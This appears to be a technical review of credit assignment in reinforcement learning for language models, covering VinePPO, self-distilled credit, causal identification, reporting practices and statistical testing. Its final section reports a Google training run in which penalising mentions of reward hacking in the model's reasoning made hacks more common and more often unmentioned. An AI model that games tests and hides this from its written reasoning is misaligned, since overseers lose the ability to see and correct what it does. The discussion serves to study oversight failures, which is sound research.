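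The estimates are noisy. With eight continuations before the first line and eight after it, the standard error of the difference is 0.23, which is larger than the effect of 0.15. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would require 76 continuations at each point.

They also take a lot of compute. Sampling eight continuations from every position in a 1,000-token response produces 8,000 continuations, or about 4 million tokens if each is as long as the text it replaces. Measuring only at 20 line breaks reduces this to 80,000 tokens, still 80 times the length of the response. Because longer responses have more positions and longer continuations, the number of tokens needed to measure every position grows with the square of the response length.

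Zhang reports that VinePPO beat the PPO baselines in its own paper on GSM8K and MATH. But the compute VinePPO uses could instead generate many more ordinary responses, and Zhang found no systematic study of which works better for a fixed compute budget. He conjectures that precise credit assignment becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer.

### Credit from a model that knows the answer

Self-distilled credit is much cheaper. The training procedure shows the model the correct answer and recalculates the probability of every token it wrote, which takes one extra forward pass per response. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, turn the change into a weight:

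$$w_t = \left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)}, \qquad A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t,0.8,1.2)\right]$$

$P_S$ is the token's probability without the answer, and $P_T$ is its probability with the answer. The scorer still determines the sign of the advantage, as in GRPO.

Suppose the model wrote "170" after "12 × 15 =" with probability 0.01, and knowing that the answer is 200 lowers this to 0.001. In a failed response, the weight is 10, clipped to 1.2. With $\lambda=0.5$, the advantage goes from −0.58 to −0.64. The 80/20 mask would instead remove this penalty, and HAPO would reduce it.

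Bayes' rule gives a good theoretical reason to use this ratio. If $P_T$ were exactly the model's distribution over texts that end in the correct answer, $P_T/P_S$ would equal the chance of reaching that answer after the token divided by the chance before it. If the token raised that chance from 25% to 40%, the ratio would be 1.6. The ratio would therefore measure the same change as the continuations, with a tiny fraction of the compute. But a model that has seen the answer may write differently from one that reaches it unaided. It might skip a useful check, and the ratio would then assign that check too little credit.

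Yang and colleagues also explain why the answer should affect only the size of the update. When they trained the model to match the predictions it made when given the answer, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The model's outputs also began to mention a "reference solution" that it had not been given.

With Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that also reads images, self-distilled credit averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks after 200 steps. GRPO averaged 53.9%, and training with it for 400 steps didn't close the gap. The gain is surprisingly large for such a small change. The setting $\lambda$ falls from 0.5 to zero over the first 50 steps, so no token's advantage changes by more than 10%, and the last 150 steps are ordinary GRPO. The main comparison has no run with shuffled weights, so it can't show whether the model's knowledge of the answer caused the gain.

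### When a comparison identifies credit

Replacing a token and continuing the text is an intervention, and Zhang sets out when its result is a causal effect. For an action $a$ and an alternative $a'$, which an experimenter draws from a stated distribution $q$, the credit is the average difference in reward:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state before the action}\right]$$

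Averaging paired runs gives an unbiased estimate if

- both runs start from the same restored state, including anything hidden that affects the outcome,
- both actions are possible there and mean the same thing in both runs, and
- both runs then use the same policy, length limit, scorer and source of randomness.

The result depends on what the token is compared with. Suppose the model writes "180" with probability 0.98 and then succeeds 90% of the time, but always fails after writing anything else. Compared with the model's second choice, "180" gets credit of 0.90. Compared with a fresh draw from the model, which is usually "180" again, it gets only 0.018. The replacement test uses the first comparison and the policy gradient uses the second, so they can give the same token different credit and both be correct.

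Restoring the state is relatively easy for plain text, because the next-token probabilities depend on the text so far. But Zhang notes that feeding the text back into the model may not exactly reproduce its internal state, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure the resulting noise. An agent's state can also include files, web sessions and databases, which copying the transcript doesn't restore.

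Zhang gives an example in which a text log can't reveal even the sign of the credit. Imagine an agent that can use tool 0 or tool 1. A status light, which the log omits, shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent always uses the tool that matches the light, and always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this log:

| | Tool 0 works | Tool 1 works | Average credit for tool 1 over tool 0 |
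|---|---|---|---|
| World A | Only when the light shows 0 | Always | +0.5 |
| World B | Always | Only when the light shows 1 | −0.5 |

Forcing the agent to use each tool under both lights would settle the question. More data of the same kind would not help, because the agent never tries the wrong tool.

The problem arises because the agent saw something that the log omits. In ordinary training, the model samples each action from probabilities that depend only on its context. If the log contains the full context, hidden facts can influence the choice only through what was logged, and with enough samples we can estimate the average effect of any action the model sometimes takes. The risk is greater when a method estimates credit from shortened transcripts or treats two states as equal because their visible text matches.

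By this standard, continuations from a restored state can support a causal claim. OAR, self-distilled credit and entropy are proxies, and Zhang argues that they need to be checked against interventions or continuations before anyone interprets them as causal. They may still improve training without passing that check.

### What papers report

Zhang also audited how 42 papers on credit assignment report their experiments:

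| Item | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that gives one score to the whole attempt | 40 |
| Test that isolates the credit method | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget as the baseline, in full | 19 |
| Extra cost of the credit method, in numbers | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |

Another seven papers repeated only the evaluation, which measures variation from sampling answers but not from training. Half of the 42 papers reported no uncertainty. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents. The papers are not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. They do suggest that papers seldom omit the ablation and more often fall short by running it only once.

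### A procedure for testing a credit method

A direct measurement can come first, because it doesn't require training. It compares the chance of success before and after individual tokens, some with high weights and some with low weights, in both correct and wrong responses. On average, high-weight tokens should raise the chance more than low-weight tokens in correct responses, and lower it more in wrong ones. The average effects are small, so the sample has to be large. With eight continuations on each side of a token, measuring 5,000 positions reduces the standard error to about 0.003, and this requires 80,000 continuations in total. Repeating the original token in some branches reveals any change caused by the procedure itself.

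The training comparison then needs four kinds of run:

| Weights | Expected result if placement matters |
|---|---|
| The method's own | Best |
| Shuffled within each response | About the same as uniform |
| Uniform, with the same average weight per response | Between the method and its reverse |
| Reversed, with the largest weights on the lowest-ranked tokens | Worst |

Shuffling the weights within each response keeps the response's total weight the same, so it also controls for any shift of weight between long and short responses or between correct and wrong ones. CreditFilter's collapse with reversed ranks shows that the reversed order is harmful, but it doesn't show that the original order is better than equal weights.

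All four runs should use the same prompts, number of samples, clipping limits and tuning effort. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, GRPO scored 7 points above DAPO on AIME 2024, so a new method could look strong with DAPO as the baseline but weak with GRPO.

#### Equal steps and equal tokens

A method that doubles response length trains on twice as many tokens per step. This gives it an advantage when runs are compared at equal steps, so they also need to be compared at equal training tokens. Neither comparison includes the compute used for continuations, hints or extra forward passes; only a comparison at equal GPU time does. A method that does better at equal steps may do worse at equal GPU time, so a reader needs both results to decide whether to use it.

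#### Several seeds

Runs with the same seed and prompt order form natural pairs. Suppose the gain from a method varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 4 points. For the usual 95% test to detect a difference, the average gain has to exceed:

| Pairs of runs | Average gain needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.9 points |
| 5 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points |

Four points is not a pessimistic assumption, since CreditFilter's MATH500 score ranged from 3 points below DAPO's to 21 points above it across three prompt orders. Most of the gains in the earlier sections are under 5 points, so three seeds would often be too few to confirm them.

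#### Length and unanswered problems

Accuracy is the share of responses that reach an answer, multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. If a baseline answers 80% of the time and is right in 75% of those cases, it scores 60%. A new method that answers 90% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases scores 63%. Its score is higher because it finishes more often, even though its answers are less reliable. The gain could still be useful, and the extra answers may come from harder problems, but it is weak evidence of better reasoning.

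The average response length, the share of unanswered problems and the accuracy at several length limits reveal such cases. These measures matter most when the limit is tight, as in the OAR experiments, where 1,024 tokens leave little room for solving competition problems.

#### Thirty problems

More attempts per problem reduce sampling noise, but not the uncertainty from testing on few problems. Suppose the difference between two models' accuracies varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points. On the 30 problems of one AIME, the average difference has a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% margin of about 7.5. On 500 problems, the margin is 1.8 points. With this spread, reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes several hundred problems.

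Seeds and problems are separate sources of error, so adding more of one doesn't make up for having too few of the other. Ten training runs evaluated on the same AIME show whether training reliably improves performance on those 30 problems, but not whether it would improve performance on others like them.

### Large models and Google's misplaced penalty

The largest models in the token- and turn-credit experiments described so far had 32 billion parameters. At least one large model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, gets a token-level signal in another way. According to Yang and colleagues, its training combines reinforcement learning with distillation from a separately trained expert model. The expert's predictions provide a target at every token, so this part of the training doesn't have to divide a final score among tokens. However, it requires a good expert, and running a second, often larger, model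 takes more compute.

Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, illustrate why with a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Reward hacking includes satisfying a test without solving the task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

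If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, silent hacks would have increased from 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the penalty by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the written reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, because it is unclear from the quoted passage whether hacking also increased in the second run.

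More precise credit assignment would not have fixed this. Suppose two responses take the same shortcut and only the one that mentions it is penalized. A perfect value function would attribute the lower score to exactly the tokens that mention the shortcut. The model would learn to stop mentioning shortcuts, perhaps even faster than with uniform credit, but it would still be rewarded for the tokens that carry them out.
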